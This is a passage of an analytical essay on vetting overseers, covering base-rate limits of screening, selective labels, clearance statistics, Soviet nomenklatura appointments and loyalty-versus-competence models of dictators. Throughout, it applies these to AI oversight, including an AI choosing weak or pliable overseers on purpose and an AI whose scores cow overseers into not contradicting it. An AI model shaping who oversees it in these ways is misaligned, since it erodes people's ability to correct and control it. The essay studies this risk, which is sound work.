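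The software screens these researchers, who are not overseers, for foreign connections rather than for their opinions of AI. But under the Pentagon's program, automated screening can now affect who gets public money to study AI. The program also revives the problem of judging people by their associations. Under the Pentagon's rules, writing a paper with a scientist in China is not enough to lose funding, and officials must look at where a researcher's money comes from and which institutions they belong to. Some academics fear that software will blur the distinction between co-authorship and these closer ties. They remember the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of scientists of Chinese descent with fraud. Prosecutors later dropped nearly all the charges. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, told Sternstein that automated tools are very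 good at finding patterns in large datasets, but that human analysts have to judge context and intent.

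## Why vetting can rarely be checked against results

An agency that vets people gets much less feedback on its decisions than a bank, which finds out within a few years which borrowers repay. The people the agency most wants to keep out are so rare that most of those flagged by even a good test are innocent, and the agency never learns how the candidates it rejected would have behaved. Both problems also affect a screening AI, because developers normally improve a model by comparing its predictions with known results.

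### Ten spies among ten thousand

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for screening government employees with polygraphs, which record heart rate and other physical reactions during questioning. It uses a hypothetical example to show how much rarity matters. In the example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the test has an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that if one liar and one truthful person are chosen at random, the liar scores as more suspicious nine times out of ten.

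The agency still has to decide how suspicious a result must look before someone fails. The committee calls a threshold "suspicious" if it catches most spies and "friendly" if it passes most innocent people.

| Threshold | Spies who fail (of 10) | Innocent people who fail (of 9,990) | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | about 1 in 200 |
| Friendly | 2 | 39 | about 1 in 20 |

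At the suspicious threshold, 80 per cent of the 10 spies fail, and so do 16 per cent of the 9,990 innocent employees. That is 8 spies and 1,598 innocent people, so only 8 of the 1,606 people who fail are spies. At the friendly threshold, only 0.39 per cent of innocent employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The friendly test gives the right verdict on 9,953 of the 10,000 employees, fewer than the 9,990 an agency would get right by testing nobody and declaring everyone innocent.

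The cause is the base rate, meaning the share of spies in the group. The committee also applied its imaginary test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. At the suspicious threshold, 4,000 guilty and 800 innocent suspects fail, so 83 per cent of those who fail are guilty. In both groups, failing the test multiplies the odds of guilt by five, because a guilty person is five times as likely to fail as an innocent one. That raises a suspect's odds of guilt from even to 5 to 1, but it raises an employee's only from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 200, so an employee who fails is still almost certainly innocent.

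Real polygraphs are probably less accurate than the imaginary one. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 in laboratory data and expected lower accuracy in actual screening. Congress directed the Energy Department to revamp its polygraph program, taking the Council's report into account. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed ending polygraph screening among the options.

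The National Research Council stressed that this arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy, so it would apply to an AI that reads personnel files. Suppose an agency wanted its AI to catch 8 of the 10 spies, and wanted half of the people it flagged to be spies. The AI could then flag only 8 of the 9,990 innocent people, a false-alarm rate 1/200 of the one in the example.

Defenders of vetting can point out that no agency relies on a single test. The committee agreed that combining methods ought to help, but it found no serious studies of such combinations. Doctors who screen healthy people with an imperfect test then use a more accurate one on those who test positive, but the committee found no accurate follow-up test for the polygraph. It advised agencies that insist on polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

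Rarity also makes it hard to measure how good a test is. Suppose all 10 spies eventually confessed, and the test had flagged 8 of them. With so few cases, the test's long-run detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. Real agencies have even less data. The committee counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, and noted that nobody knows the true base rate because some spies are never caught.

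Pliable overseers are probably far more common than spies, so a test for pliability would not raise false alarms on this scale. But occasions that reveal pliability are rare. If the AI is good, an overseer could serve for years before the AI made a serious mistake that the overseer's own evidence plainly exposed.

### Candidates who never serve

Even if untrustworthy people were common, an agency could check only some of its decisions. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes come only from defendants whom judges chose to release. In vetting, the agency doesn't learn how the candidates it rejected would have behaved in the job.

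| | Would be trustworthy in the post | Would not be trustworthy in the post |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Observable only as an absence of known trouble | Observable if the misconduct comes to light |
| **Rejected** | Never observable | Never observable |

For bail, the top row is easy to fill in because courts record every missed hearing, but vetting officials have trouble with even that row. Robert Hanssen sold FBI secrets to Moscow, with interruptions, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. For more than twenty years he looked like a vetting success, and anyone training a model on the bureau's records would have labeled him trustworthy. Other spies are presumably never discovered.

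The missing facts in the bottom row may not exist at all. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows that a rejected person's outcome may exist but be hidden, or may come into being only through acceptance. A blood type is a clear example of a hidden fact. Whether a rejected candidate would have become a pliable overseer may be closer to the second kind, since it would have depended on their manager and workload in the job.

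The gap affects some comparisons between humans and AI more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether software could do better than its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, but there were no such records for loans that an officer had refused and the software would have approved.

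The same would happen in vetting. Suppose adjudicators rejected 100 of 1,000 candidates, and a new screening AI would have accepted 60 of those 100. The agency's records are consistent with all 60 serving well, which would make the AI a great improvement, but also with all 60 leaking secrets. A randomised trial, in which some officials get advice from the AI and others don't, can narrow the range of possibilities. But D'Amour explains that it can't show exactly how well the AI would do if it decided alone.

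### Why more data does not fill the gap

For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) had data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City, but they did not know what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. A dataset ten times larger would have lacked this information for roughly the same share of defendants.

The researchers got around part of the problem by using differences between judges. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release many people whom strict ones would have jailed, and the court then learns how those people behave. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had an algorithm choose which of them to jail, and compared its choices with those of stricter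 judges. The stricter judges jailed an extra 13 per cent of defendants and reduced missed court appearances by 18.7 per cent. If the algorithm had jailed the same number of people, in order of predicted risk, missed appearances would have fallen by 32.9 per cent.

This is good evidence that software can beat human judgment where outcomes are visible. Part of the method might apply to clearances, since adjudicators presumably differ in strictness and an agency could assign files to them at random. But the method also requires reliable outcome data on the people who were cleared, and betrayal can go undetected. It also can't provide outcomes for candidates whom even the most lenient adjudicator would reject.

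A more capable model might notice things in a file that people miss, or uncover misconduct by employees who already have clearances, which would fill in more of the table's top row. But it could only predict how rejected candidates would have behaved. Researchers sometimes use predictions to fill in missing outcomes. To estimate what would happen if judges released different people, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, and they had evidence that this assumption did not distort their results much. Without such evidence, an agency that filled in missing outcomes with a model's predictions would be checking the model against that model's own predictions.

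Leaving the rejected candidates out is no better. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a case in which the error measured on accepted people alone keeps falling as the model moves towards an extreme setting. The same could happen in vetting, because an agency that counts only the bad people it let in can improve its score by letting in fewer people, however many good candidates it loses.

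Developers could instead train a model on past decisions, which are plentiful, but it would learn what officials tend to decide. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, points out that a success enters the records only if the candidate got through every earlier stage. Suppose a suitable applicant has a 50 per cent chance that a recruiter opens their file, then a 20 per cent chance of an interview, then a 50 per cent chance of an offer. Their overall chance of an offer is 5 per cent, so a model that treated "no offer" as "unsuitable" would be wrong about 95 of every 100 such applicants.

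### Which mistakes get corrected

An agency that discovers a spy in its ranks holds an inquiry and tightens its rules. It gets no such feedback after rejecting someone who would have served well, because that person finds another job and the agency hears nothing more. The agency therefore corrects mainly the mistakes it sees, and has little reason to drop a rule that rejects good people.

Agencies are left with proxies such as debt, heavy drinking and foreign ties, many of them plausible. To find out how strong a proxy is, an agency would have to compare people who have the trait with people who don't, and see how many in each group go on to betray the agency. If the agency consistently rejects applicants with large debts, it will have few indebted employees to compare, so applying the rule strictly makes it harder to learn whether the rule works.

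The National Research Council questioned whether past drug use, or lying about it during a polygraph test, predicts future spying. It found only one field study that directly measured the polygraph's accuracy in screening job applicants, and that study was flawed. Agencies can keep using a test without such evidence because it is useful in other ways. People who believe the polygraph works may confess or decide not to apply. The council thought these benefits were likely but separate from accuracy, and it warned that too much faith in the test could lead agencies to relax their other precautions.

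Private employers have similar trouble with personality questionnaires. Some questionnaires try to discourage faking by making people choose between equally flattering statements. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 219 professionals and answers generated by three leading AI models, which found that this format did not consistently prevent faking.

### What agencies can observe

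Agencies do see some outcomes, since they record security violations and receive alerts from continuous vetting about people who already hold clearances. In an earlier survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, agencies named such up-to-date information as the main benefit of the current vetting reforms. The Performance Accountability Council reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people each quarter. It also cites a DCSA estimate that continuous vetting finds problems three years earlier than the old reinvestigations did for high-risk posts, and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones.

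Events this common ease the problem of rarity. An agency could check, for instance, whether employees who had debts when they were hired later commit more security violations. This check would be useful and require no new technology, but it would leave out everyone the agency rejected because of debt.

Many alerts also concern the same things officials looked for at the start. If people with past debts later set off alerts about new debts, the agency has learned that money trouble tends to recur, but not that it leads to espionage. Most alerts are also minor. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and classed 92 per cent as low risk and 2 per cent as high risk. DCSA was still gathering information on how its own alerts are resolved.

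Official figures on vetting mostly measure speed and volume. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* lists twelve indicators, including processing times, backlogs, enrolments and alerts, but none for mistaken rejections or betrayals that vetting missed.

Even the figures on speed have been unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found that 118 were inaccurate and 73 incomplete, or 63 per cent in all. Of the 42 that measured the timeliness of the clearance process, 36 were wrong. Most of those errors arose because DCSA removed the slowest tenth of cases separately within each phase, when it should have removed the slowest tenth overall and then averaged each phase over the rest. This made the process look faster than it was.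 At one agency, the average time to start a case came out as 28 days instead of 36.

Most of the other statistics were counts of cases or people. The Treasury, for example, reported starting 51 Top Secret investigations of government staff, but its records contained six. The auditors compared agencies' totals with their case records, so they did not test whether adjudicators had cleared the right people. They found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence assesses progress only on timeliness and does not similarly use its data to manage quality or risk. Six of the seven agencies had no figure for how long they take to remove someone's access after confirming an alert about an imminent threat.

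The office neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendations at the time, but the Performance Accountability Council has since said it will address them. The council has also begun to report the time taken by all investigations instead of the fastest 90 per cent. It says this raised the average for high-risk posts from 67 days to 82 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Officials also visit about 30 agencies a year to review case files and manuals. They can establish from these visits whether staff followed the rules, but not whether the rules pick out the right people.

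Exercises come closer to measuring how well someone would do an overseer's job, because the designer knows the right answer and can see both missed errors and needless objections. If every applicant completed a test assignment before the decision, an employer would also have some results for the people it rejected. A good result would still only show how someone did on one exercise that they knew mattered. Knowing that their tests mattered also tempted the launch officers at Malmstrom to cheat.

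## How the Soviet Communist Party controlled appointments

In the Soviet Union, a single Communist Party committee kept the file on a candidate, approved the appointment and decided when it ended, for factory managers as well as ministers. A security clearance in the United States, by contrast, only makes someone eligible for a post that an employer has offered them. Few officials appointed through the Soviet system openly opposed their leaders. Historians disagree about why, and some of their explanations do not involve selecting people for loyalty.

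### Two lists

The Soviet Communist Party kept lists of the posts it controlled and of the people approved to fill them. These lists were called the *nomenklatura*, a word Russians later also used for the officials themselves, as a class. A party manual quoted in the World Socialist Movement's *Book Review* defines the nomenklatura as a list of the highest positions, for which party committees examine, recommend and confirm the candidates.

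Each party committee, from the Central Committee in Moscow down to the districts, kept two lists. The basic list set out the posts the committee was responsible for filling, and the registration list named people suitable for them. Harasymiw (1969), in *Nomenklatura*, pieced together the details from party manuals and journals. The CIA's *Summary of Nomenklatura* (1984) condenses a book by Michael Voslensky, a Soviet historian who had held listed posts before he defected in 1972. Both describe the decades after Stalin, when higher bodies controlled the more important posts.

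| Who controlled the post | Examples |
|---|---|
| Politburo (the party's small top committee) | Ministers, ambassadors |
| Secretariat (the Central Committee's executive office) | Deputy ministers, directors of institutes |
| City committee | Managers of factories that made consumer goods |
| District committee | Chairmen of collective farms |

The lists varied with local conditions. A district committee did not have to confirm every branch secretary of the Communist youth league, but it was supposed to do so on newly founded state farms, where young people had arrived from all over the country. Committees also used the registration list to monitor people in lower posts. In 1967 one district secretary reported adding the party secretaries of factory workshops to the district's registration list to improve the quality of these secretaries, although the factories' own party organisations filled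 those posts.

### Filling a vacancy

When a listed post became vacant, the committee's staff looked for a suitable person and read their file. A typical file held a questionnaire, a short autobiography and a character reference from the candidate's workplace. The questionnaire asked about social origin, education, previous jobs and time spent abroad. Under Stalin it also asked whether the candidate had ever wavered in carrying out the party line or had belonged to an opposition group.

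The ministry, factory or trade union that nominally employed a person needed the party committee's consent before it could formally appoint or dismiss them. Harasymiw quotes a 1962 handbook under which a Communist director could not release anyone from a listed post without the party body's decision.

For elected posts, the party proposed a candidate and the members voted. The party had about 350,000 branches in workplaces and villages, called primary organisations. In 1969 their members rejected 534 candidates for branch secretary, or about one in 650 if each branch considered one candidate. Sometimes officials skipped the vote. In 1956 two officials in a city in Kazakhstan replaced the council chairman with a comrade "who had been elected by no one", as a Soviet commentator later complained.

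Lenin named four criteria for appointments: reliability, political attitude, qualifications and administrative ability. Voslensky thought politics came first in practice. In his invented example, a party member called "Ivan Stupidov" gets a scientific post over an "Albert Einstein" who is not a member.

Voslensky had broken with the regime and was writing to warn the West about it, and the party could not really have managed with many Stupidovs. *Ideologues and Pragmatists* (Stotland, 2010) describes a persistent shortage of qualified people that pulled Soviet leaders between practical and ideological demands. *Leaders and Their Institutions* (Rees) reports that the party favoured recruits with higher education after 1939. To get more from failing farms in the 1960s, the party replaced their chairmen with agricultural specialists from its apparatus, but also with political leaders who had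 no farming expertise. The balance it struck between loyalty and competence changed with its needs, and economists have since modelled this trade-off formally.

### From a records office to a ruling class

The system began in April 1919, during the civil war, when the Central Committee set up a Registration and Distribution Department, known by its Russian abbreviation Uchraspred, to register party members and assign them to managerial jobs. The Orgburo, a committee for organisational business, continued to make the highest party appointments. The Secretariat's staff grew from 30 in 1919 to 600 in 1921 and 767 by 1925.

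In April 1922 the Central Committee made Stalin General Secretary, which put him in charge of the Secretariat. The notice in the party newspaper *Pravda* merely listed him with two colleagues, Molotov and Kuibyshev. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* reprints the notice and explains that the party had created the post to make administration more orderly, supervise personnel work and enforce decisions. In March 1924 the party merged Uchraspred, the office that held the personnel records, with the department that organised and instructed local branches, so one office now kept the records and supervised the people in them.

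By the 1930s the Politburo was confirming a vast number of appointments, most of which the Orgburo had already processed. The Politburo met formally 47 times in 1932 but only nine times in 1936, and between meetings its members approved decisions when consulted individually. They could object, but Rees found that they very seldom did.

Scattered figures show roughly how many posts the party controlled. The party committee of the Western province, around Smolensk, controlled 3,085 in 1936. One Moscow district had 800 in 1940, more than half of them in the party's own apparatus. In 1959 the city and district committees of Kirghizia, one of the smaller Soviet republics, together controlled 12,590. Voslensky estimated that the nomenklatura of the whole country numbered about 750,000 people around 1980, or about three million with their families.

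Party leaders sometimes tried to shorten the lists. In the 1960s the Soviet Central Committee shortened its own list and told lower committees to do the same, and Hungary's Central Committee removed about 40 per cent of the posts from its list. But many of the Hungarian posts moved to the lists of lower party committees. A Hungarian factory director still could not decide alone about staff whose jobs were on a party list.

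### The circular flow of power

The American historian Robert Daniels gave the best-known explanation of how an office that handled personnel files could produce a dictator, which he called the "circular flow of power". On paper, party members chose delegates to a national congress, the congress elected the Central Committee, and the Central Committee chose the Politburo and the Secretariat. In practice, the Secretariat also decided who became a provincial party secretary. The encyclopedia article *Party Congresses and Conferences* explains that these secretaries handpicked their delegations to the congress, which then endorsed the leaders who had appointed the secretaries.

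Daniels thought that the flow began in 1921, before Stalin became General Secretary, when a party congress issued detailed instructions for examining, recommending and promoting party workers. The reform seemed a commendable effort to bring new people into the upper ranks, but the people it promoted depended on the party apparatus for their status. "Owing their political existence to the Secretariat", Daniels wrote in a passage that Harasymiw quotes, they could hardly be anything but its willing creatures.

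James Harris, a historian at the University of Leeds, disputes the usual account of the arrangement, in which Stalin gave secretaries job security and they gave him the votes to remove his rivals one after another. In *Stalin as General Secretary*, Harris (2009) notes that scholars began to doubt in the late 1970s whether Stalin could be sure of party officials' personal loyalty, and he thinks the Soviet archives have since strengthened their case.

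### An office that could not cope

The first part of Harris's objection is practical. In February 1917 the party had about 20,000 members, most of them well-educated revolutionaries. By the mid-1920s it had more than 500,000, with much less schooling on average, and it was trying to run a country. Its provincial organisations were growing fast and needed staff. Harris (2017) writes in *The Bolshevik Party Transformed* that the Secretariat could barely keep up and mostly assigned people "completely blindly", a phrase he takes from the party's archives. He found very little evidence in the archives that Stalin used the office to appoint people for their loyalty to him.

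Harris therefore argues that provincial secretaries supported Stalin for another reason, their working conditions. Feuds were common in local government, both between councils and their own executive committees and between district committees and the provincial committees above them. These feuds sometimes stopped all work, and the preferred remedy was to transfer the people involved to another organisation.

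In late 1923 Leon Trotsky, by then Stalin's main rival, demanded that members elect every party committee and that the party stop assigning officials from above. Elections might have worked in Moscow or Petrograd, which had many educated and experienced people. But a secretary in a poor province, with many barely literate members and hardly anyone who could run an office, expected elections to produce more feuds, and without assignments from above he would have lost the usual means of ending them. As the dispute with Trotsky continued, local officials complained that each new round disrupted their practical work. They welcomed the leadership's calls for unity and raised few objections when the party expelled Trotsky in 1927.

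Harris stresses the secretaries' concern for stable administration, but elections also threatened their jobs. The two motives are hard to tell apart, because a secretary could sincerely believe that his province would fall into chaos without him. Harris makes a claim about secretaries throughout the Soviet Union, but the local records he cites come from only two regions, Vinnytsia in Ukraine and the Urals, and he presents the article as a first sketch of a longer project.

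### The reply from the older view

Appointments are central to Stephen Kotkin's biography of Stalin, whose first volume came out in 2014. In *The Leader and the System*, a review of that book and another, David-Fox (2016) describes Kotkin's Stalin as having a dictatorship over the party apparatus and a "cadre machine", *cadres* being the party's word for its personnel. Kotkin also argues that Trotsky wanted to build his own dictatorship over industry to trump Stalin's. If he is right, at least one well-placed contemporary thought that the power to appoint was real.

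The archival evidence also weakens the case for the circular flow less than it might seem to. Stalin did not have to know the opinions of half a million members to control a congress. If 100 provinces each send ten delegates, all chosen by the provincial secretary, a leader who can count on 51 secretaries has 510 of the 1,000 votes, even if his clerks have assigned everyone else in the country blindly. Harris's phrase "for the most part" allows for a few dozen careful choices, and those might have left no trace, since nobody had to record loyalty to Stalin as the reason for an appointment.

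This reply shows only that the older view could be true. Rigby's draft paper *Stalin* (1983), written before the archives opened, provides some positive evidence for it. Rigby traced the membership of the Central Committee and concluded that Stalin had steadily filled it with his own followers and their followers, and had virtually finished doing so by 1930.

Rees thinks the archives suggest that Stalin was more powerful in the 1920s than historians had realised, but also that earlier scholars exaggerated the role of the Secretariat and the Orgburo. From 1929 Stalin did not attend either body's formal meetings and left them to his lieutenants. Rees takes his absence as a sign of how much authority he already had.

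Historians dispute even the most famous testimony. A few months after Stalin's appointment, Lenin is supposed to have warned that Stalin now held immense power. Kotkin suspects that other people concocted parts of Lenin's last dictated notes. Oleg Khlevniuk, whose Stalin biography David-Fox also reviews, has no doubt that Lenin took steps against Stalin in those weeks.

### The party's own inspectors

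The party also had a Central Control Commission, whose officials checked other officials and enforced party discipline. Its head had to give up his seat on the Politburo during his term, presumably to keep some distance from the leaders, but he still attended the Politburo's meetings. In 1928, when the Politburo was divided over policy, Stalin gave leading members of the commission a casting vote. Rees calls this a ruse that helped Stalin to outmanoeuvre his opponents.

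Something similar happened in the provinces. By the late 1920s the commission's local branches had fallen under the influence of the party committees they were supposed to police, and did little more than carry out minor tasks for them. A provincial first secretary was very powerful, and Moscow was often far away and hard to reach, so an inspector who quarrelled with him could probably expect little help.

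The same distance limited how much Moscow gained from controlling appointments. Secretaries who voted with the leadership at congresses often did as they pleased at home. Soviet publications complained for decades that local leaders filled listed posts from a small circle of friends. The circular flow explains why secretaries supported the leadership in votes and debates, but it does not show that they obeyed it more generally.

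### Three ways to get compliant officials

A person who controls appointments can gain compliance in three ways. He can choose people who are loyal to him. He can make their tenure depend on him, so that they risk their jobs if they disagree. Or he can, perhaps unknowingly, fill posts with people whose interests already match his own.

A vote for Stalin at a congress looks the same whether officials were loyal to him, afraid of losing their own jobs, or shared his interests. These motives can be told apart only when circumstances change. Loyal officials would probably stand by their patron even when they could safely desert him. Fearful ones would probably grow bolder once the danger had passed, and those who shared his interests would probably turn on him if he started to threaten them.

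Rigby argues that in the 1920s most of Stalin's supporters stayed in line because they would have fallen with him if he had lost. Around 1930, once he had beaten his main rivals, no other faction was waiting to take their jobs. Some began to want a say in policy, and there is fairly good evidence that some questioned his leadership. We would not expect people chosen for personal loyalty to change their behaviour so soon after he won. Stalin did not rely on their loyalty, and by 1939 he had removed four-fifths of the Central Committee elected in 1934. Most of those he removed had died.

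The strongest evidence that Stalin selected people for loyalty comes from his inner circle. Apart from Stalin, 21 people kept a place on the Central Committee from 1934 to 1939, and 15 of them were prominent supporters of his, most of whom saw him almost daily. Five men who had joined his closest supporters by the early 1920s were still in the Politburo thirty years later. But Rigby doubts that affection or gratitude had much to do with this. A leader may find it easier to work with people whose strengths and weaknesses he knows.

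After Stalin's death, the Central Committee had more freedom to choose between leaders. Rigby's figures show how safe its full members were in each period.

| Period | Average share of full members who lost their place each year |
|---|---|
| 1939 to Stalin's death | under 3% |
| 1952 to 1956 | over 8% |
| 1956 to 1961 | 12% |
| 1966 to 1981 (Brezhnev) | almost 4% |

In June 1957 most of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev as party leader. The Central Committee, many of whose members owed him their careers, kept him in office, as the circular flow predicts. Yet Khrushchev kept replacing officials, and in 1961 he wrote regular turnover into the party's rules. In October 1964 the Central Committee approved his removal. Officials who had backed him in 1957 abandoned him after he made their jobs less secure, though his failures in farming and foreign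 policy had also weakened his support. His successor, Leonid Brezhnev, became known for "stability of cadres", a policy of leaving officials in their posts.

Voslensky described the officials of the Brezhnev years as a class with shared interests. Officially, the body that had appointed someone on the list could dismiss them, but it hardly ever did. Listed officials had special food shops and holidays twice as long as an ordinary worker's. Voslensky noted that the main policies stayed the same under very different General Secretaries, and inferred that the later ones were carrying out the wishes of the whole class. On that account, the appointer had come to depend on the officials as much as they depended on him.

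For most officials, then, the risk of dismissal and the interests they shared with their leaders explain the evidence better than selection for loyalty does. It is harder to say which of the first two mattered more, because the leaders who could dismiss a secretary also protected arrangements that suited him.

The Secretariat could have assigned officials without testing their loyalty and still faced a friendly party congress if it could reassign them later, or if almost anyone who ran a provincial party office would have found open elections alarming. Similarly, an AI whose scores decided whether overseers kept their jobs might discourage them from contradicting it, even if it had picked them at random.

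### China's lists

China's Communist Party adopted the system from the Soviet Union and still uses it. The lists cover posts in the government, courts, universities, state enterprises, research institutes, religious organisations, museums and hospitals. China holds elections for some offices, but every important post is on a party list. Hon Chan, who studied how the party managed its officials in the 1990s, called the system a key instrument of party control.

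In 1983 Chinese leaders considered a plan to reduce the number of officials under central management from about 13,000 to 7,000 and leave more decisions to lower levels. Since 1984 China's Central Committee has had two lists. The first contains about 5,000 senior posts, for which it must approve every appointment and removal. The second contains tens of thousands of lower posts, which other party bodies fill, but they must report the appointments to the centre. Soviet party committees had used their registration lists much like this second list, to monitor people they did not appoint.

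The lists allow the party to direct the state without formally replacing it. New Left Review's *‘The party’s strength comes from organization.’*, an essay on party and state in China, cites Stalin's 1926 formula that the party should combine the work of all the mass organisations and direct it towards a single goal, but should not "be identified with the Soviets, with the state power". Control of appointments makes this possible, because a ministry or court can keep its own name and legal powers while the party decides who runs it. China reduced this separation in 2018, when the party's Organization Department, which manages the central lists, absorbed the state agency that had administered the civil service.

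## When the selector wants loyalty

A ruler who controls appointments can appoint people who will not turn against him, but they may be bad at their jobs. Economists and political scientists have modeled when a ruler would accept that tradeoff. The models are about dictators, but they also help to work out what would have to be true for an AI to choose weak overseers on purpose.

### Why a frightened ruler hires mediocre advisers

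Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published the first formal model of the choice between loyalty and competence in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of them called it a "toy model", too simple for precise forecasts, and said its main point was that competent subordinates tend to notice a leader's weaknesses and change sides. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) uses a newer version with three characters: a ruler, an adviser and a challenger who wants the ruler's job.

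When the challenger makes a move, the ruler may be vulnerable or safe, and he can't tell which. He can pay for a strong defence, which always works. Doing nothing saves the money, but he loses power if he was vulnerable. He relies on the adviser to tell him whether he is in danger. The adviser can betray him by hiding the danger, and the challenger will reward the adviser for this after winning. Only the adviser knows how large that reward would be.

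Every adviser in the model notices real danger, but a mediocre one also sees danger where there is none. When a competent adviser sees danger, he can be fairly sure that the ruler will fall without a defence. A mediocre adviser has to allow for a false alarm. If he hides the danger and the ruler turns out to be safe, the ruler will discover the betrayal and punish him. So an adviser who sees danger betrays the ruler only if

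p > (w + f) / (R + f)

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, w is the adviser's wage, f is the punishment for a failed betrayal and R is the challenger's reward. Betrayal is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to succeed that it makes up for the wage the adviser gives up and the punishment he risks. Competence raises p. If the ruler is vulnerable on a share q of occasions, and the adviser recognises a share θ of the safe ones, then p = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − θ)).

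Here is an invented example of why a ruler might prefer the worse adviser. Suppose there are 1,000 challenges and the ruler is vulnerable in 200 of them. A sharp adviser recognises 90 per cent of the safe occasions and a mediocre one recognises 50 per cent. The punishment is as bad as losing four times the wage. The challenger's reward exceeds three times the wage in 10 per cent of cases and eleven times the wage in 1 per cent.

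| | Sharp adviser | Mediocre adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Times he sees danger | 280 | 600 |
| Times the danger is real | 200 | 200 |
| Reward needed to tempt him | over 3 times his wage | over 11 times his wage |
| Betrayals | 28 | 6 |
| Times the ruler loses power | 20 | 2 |
| Times the ruler pays for a defence | 252 | 594 |

The mediocre adviser saves the ruler from 18 overthrows but makes him pay for 342 more defences, or 19 for each overthrow avoided. A ruler who expects a comfortable retirement might find that too expensive and hire the sharp adviser. One who expects his successor to execute him would probably pay for the extra defences and hire the mediocre adviser.

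Egorov and Sonin argue that this fear can reinforce itself. A ruler who represses his opponents faces fewer challenges, but anyone who overthrows him has more reason to repress him in turn. Because the ruler has more to lose, he chooses less competent advisers and so makes worse decisions. They offer this as an explanation for disasters such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They acknowledge exceptions, such as Francisco Franco, who brought capable reformers into Spain's government in the late 1950s.

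"Loyalty" in this model means only that the adviser does not betray the ruler. A mediocre adviser may intensely dislike the ruler but not betray him because he can't tell when it would be safe to do so.

### Nowhere else to go

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. In each round of his model, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and that choice determines the ruler's chance of surviving. The subordinate also does an ordinary job, such as running the economy. If the ruler falls, his successor may hire someone who is out of work. A competent subordinate is more likely to be hired, and so has less reason to protect the present ruler, while a less competent one needs him to stay in power.

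Rulers who care about economic results therefore hire abler people and lose power sooner. Rulers who put more weight on the future hire incompetent subordinates more often. Zakharov notes that this fits the observation that long-serving dictators do not deliver better economic performance.

Armies offer a parallel. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that dictators worry less that a competent army will stage a coup than that it will not fight for them, since it often survives a change of regime intact. Such an army is dependable mainly when rebels threaten the whole elite. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016) applies similar reasoning to political patrons, who can seldom know how loyal their followers are. On this view, followers are useful to a patron if they are nearly certain to suffer when the patron falls, as Stalin's supporters were in the 1920s.

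The two models point to different people when applied to oversight. Pryce, the candidate for the power-grid job who can't read an oil test, resembles Egorov and Sonin's mediocre adviser, because he would not know when the AI was wrong. Zakharov's model points to someone who might know but has a reason to keep quiet, such as an engineer who has only ever supervised one AI system and would struggle to find other work if the utility scrapped it. A test of technical skill would detect only the first problem.

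### Promotions in China

Researchers have unusually good data on this subject from China's Communist Party, because official biographies record where politicians worked and the government publishes each province's economic growth. For years, a popular explanation of China's rapid growth was that the party promoted local officials who delivered it.

Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, used a new database of Central Committee members' careers to test whether strong economic growth earned officials a higher rank. They developed a statistical method to estimate how various traits related to rank, because the party reveals members' ranks only in part. They found no evidence that growth helped anyone's rank at any party congress since the economic reforms began. Factional ties to top leaders, education and success in collecting provincial revenue all played substantial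 roles.

*Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2014; journal version 2015) examines whether connections and economic growth jointly affect promotion. The researchers followed the party secretaries and governors of China's 31 provinces from 1993 to 2009. The Politburo Standing Committee, the seven or nine people at the top of the party, decides which of these leaders to promote. The researchers counted a leader as connected if he had worked in the same branch of the party or government as a committee member at the same time.

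In an average year, a provincial leader had a 7 per cent chance of promotion. When growth was faster by one standard deviation (a typical difference in the data), that chance rose by 5.3 percentage points more for connected leaders than for unconnected ones. Leaders with weak growth were unlikely to be promoted whether or not they had connections. Connections to senior politicians who did not decide promotions showed no such pattern, which suggests that the connected leaders were not simply people already likely to rise quickly.

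Jia and colleagues explain the result with a model in which top leaders benefit from an able colleague only if they themselves stay in power. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the leaders have a 90 per cent chance of staying in power if they promote a connected official and a 60 per cent chance if they promote an unconnected one. Extra ability is then worth 50 per cent more to them in the connected official. If connections helped by giving leaders better information about a province's economy, that advantage should fade as an official's record grows longer, but the researchers did not find that it did. The combined effect was also stronger when the official was much younger than his connection at the top, and so less likely to be a rival.

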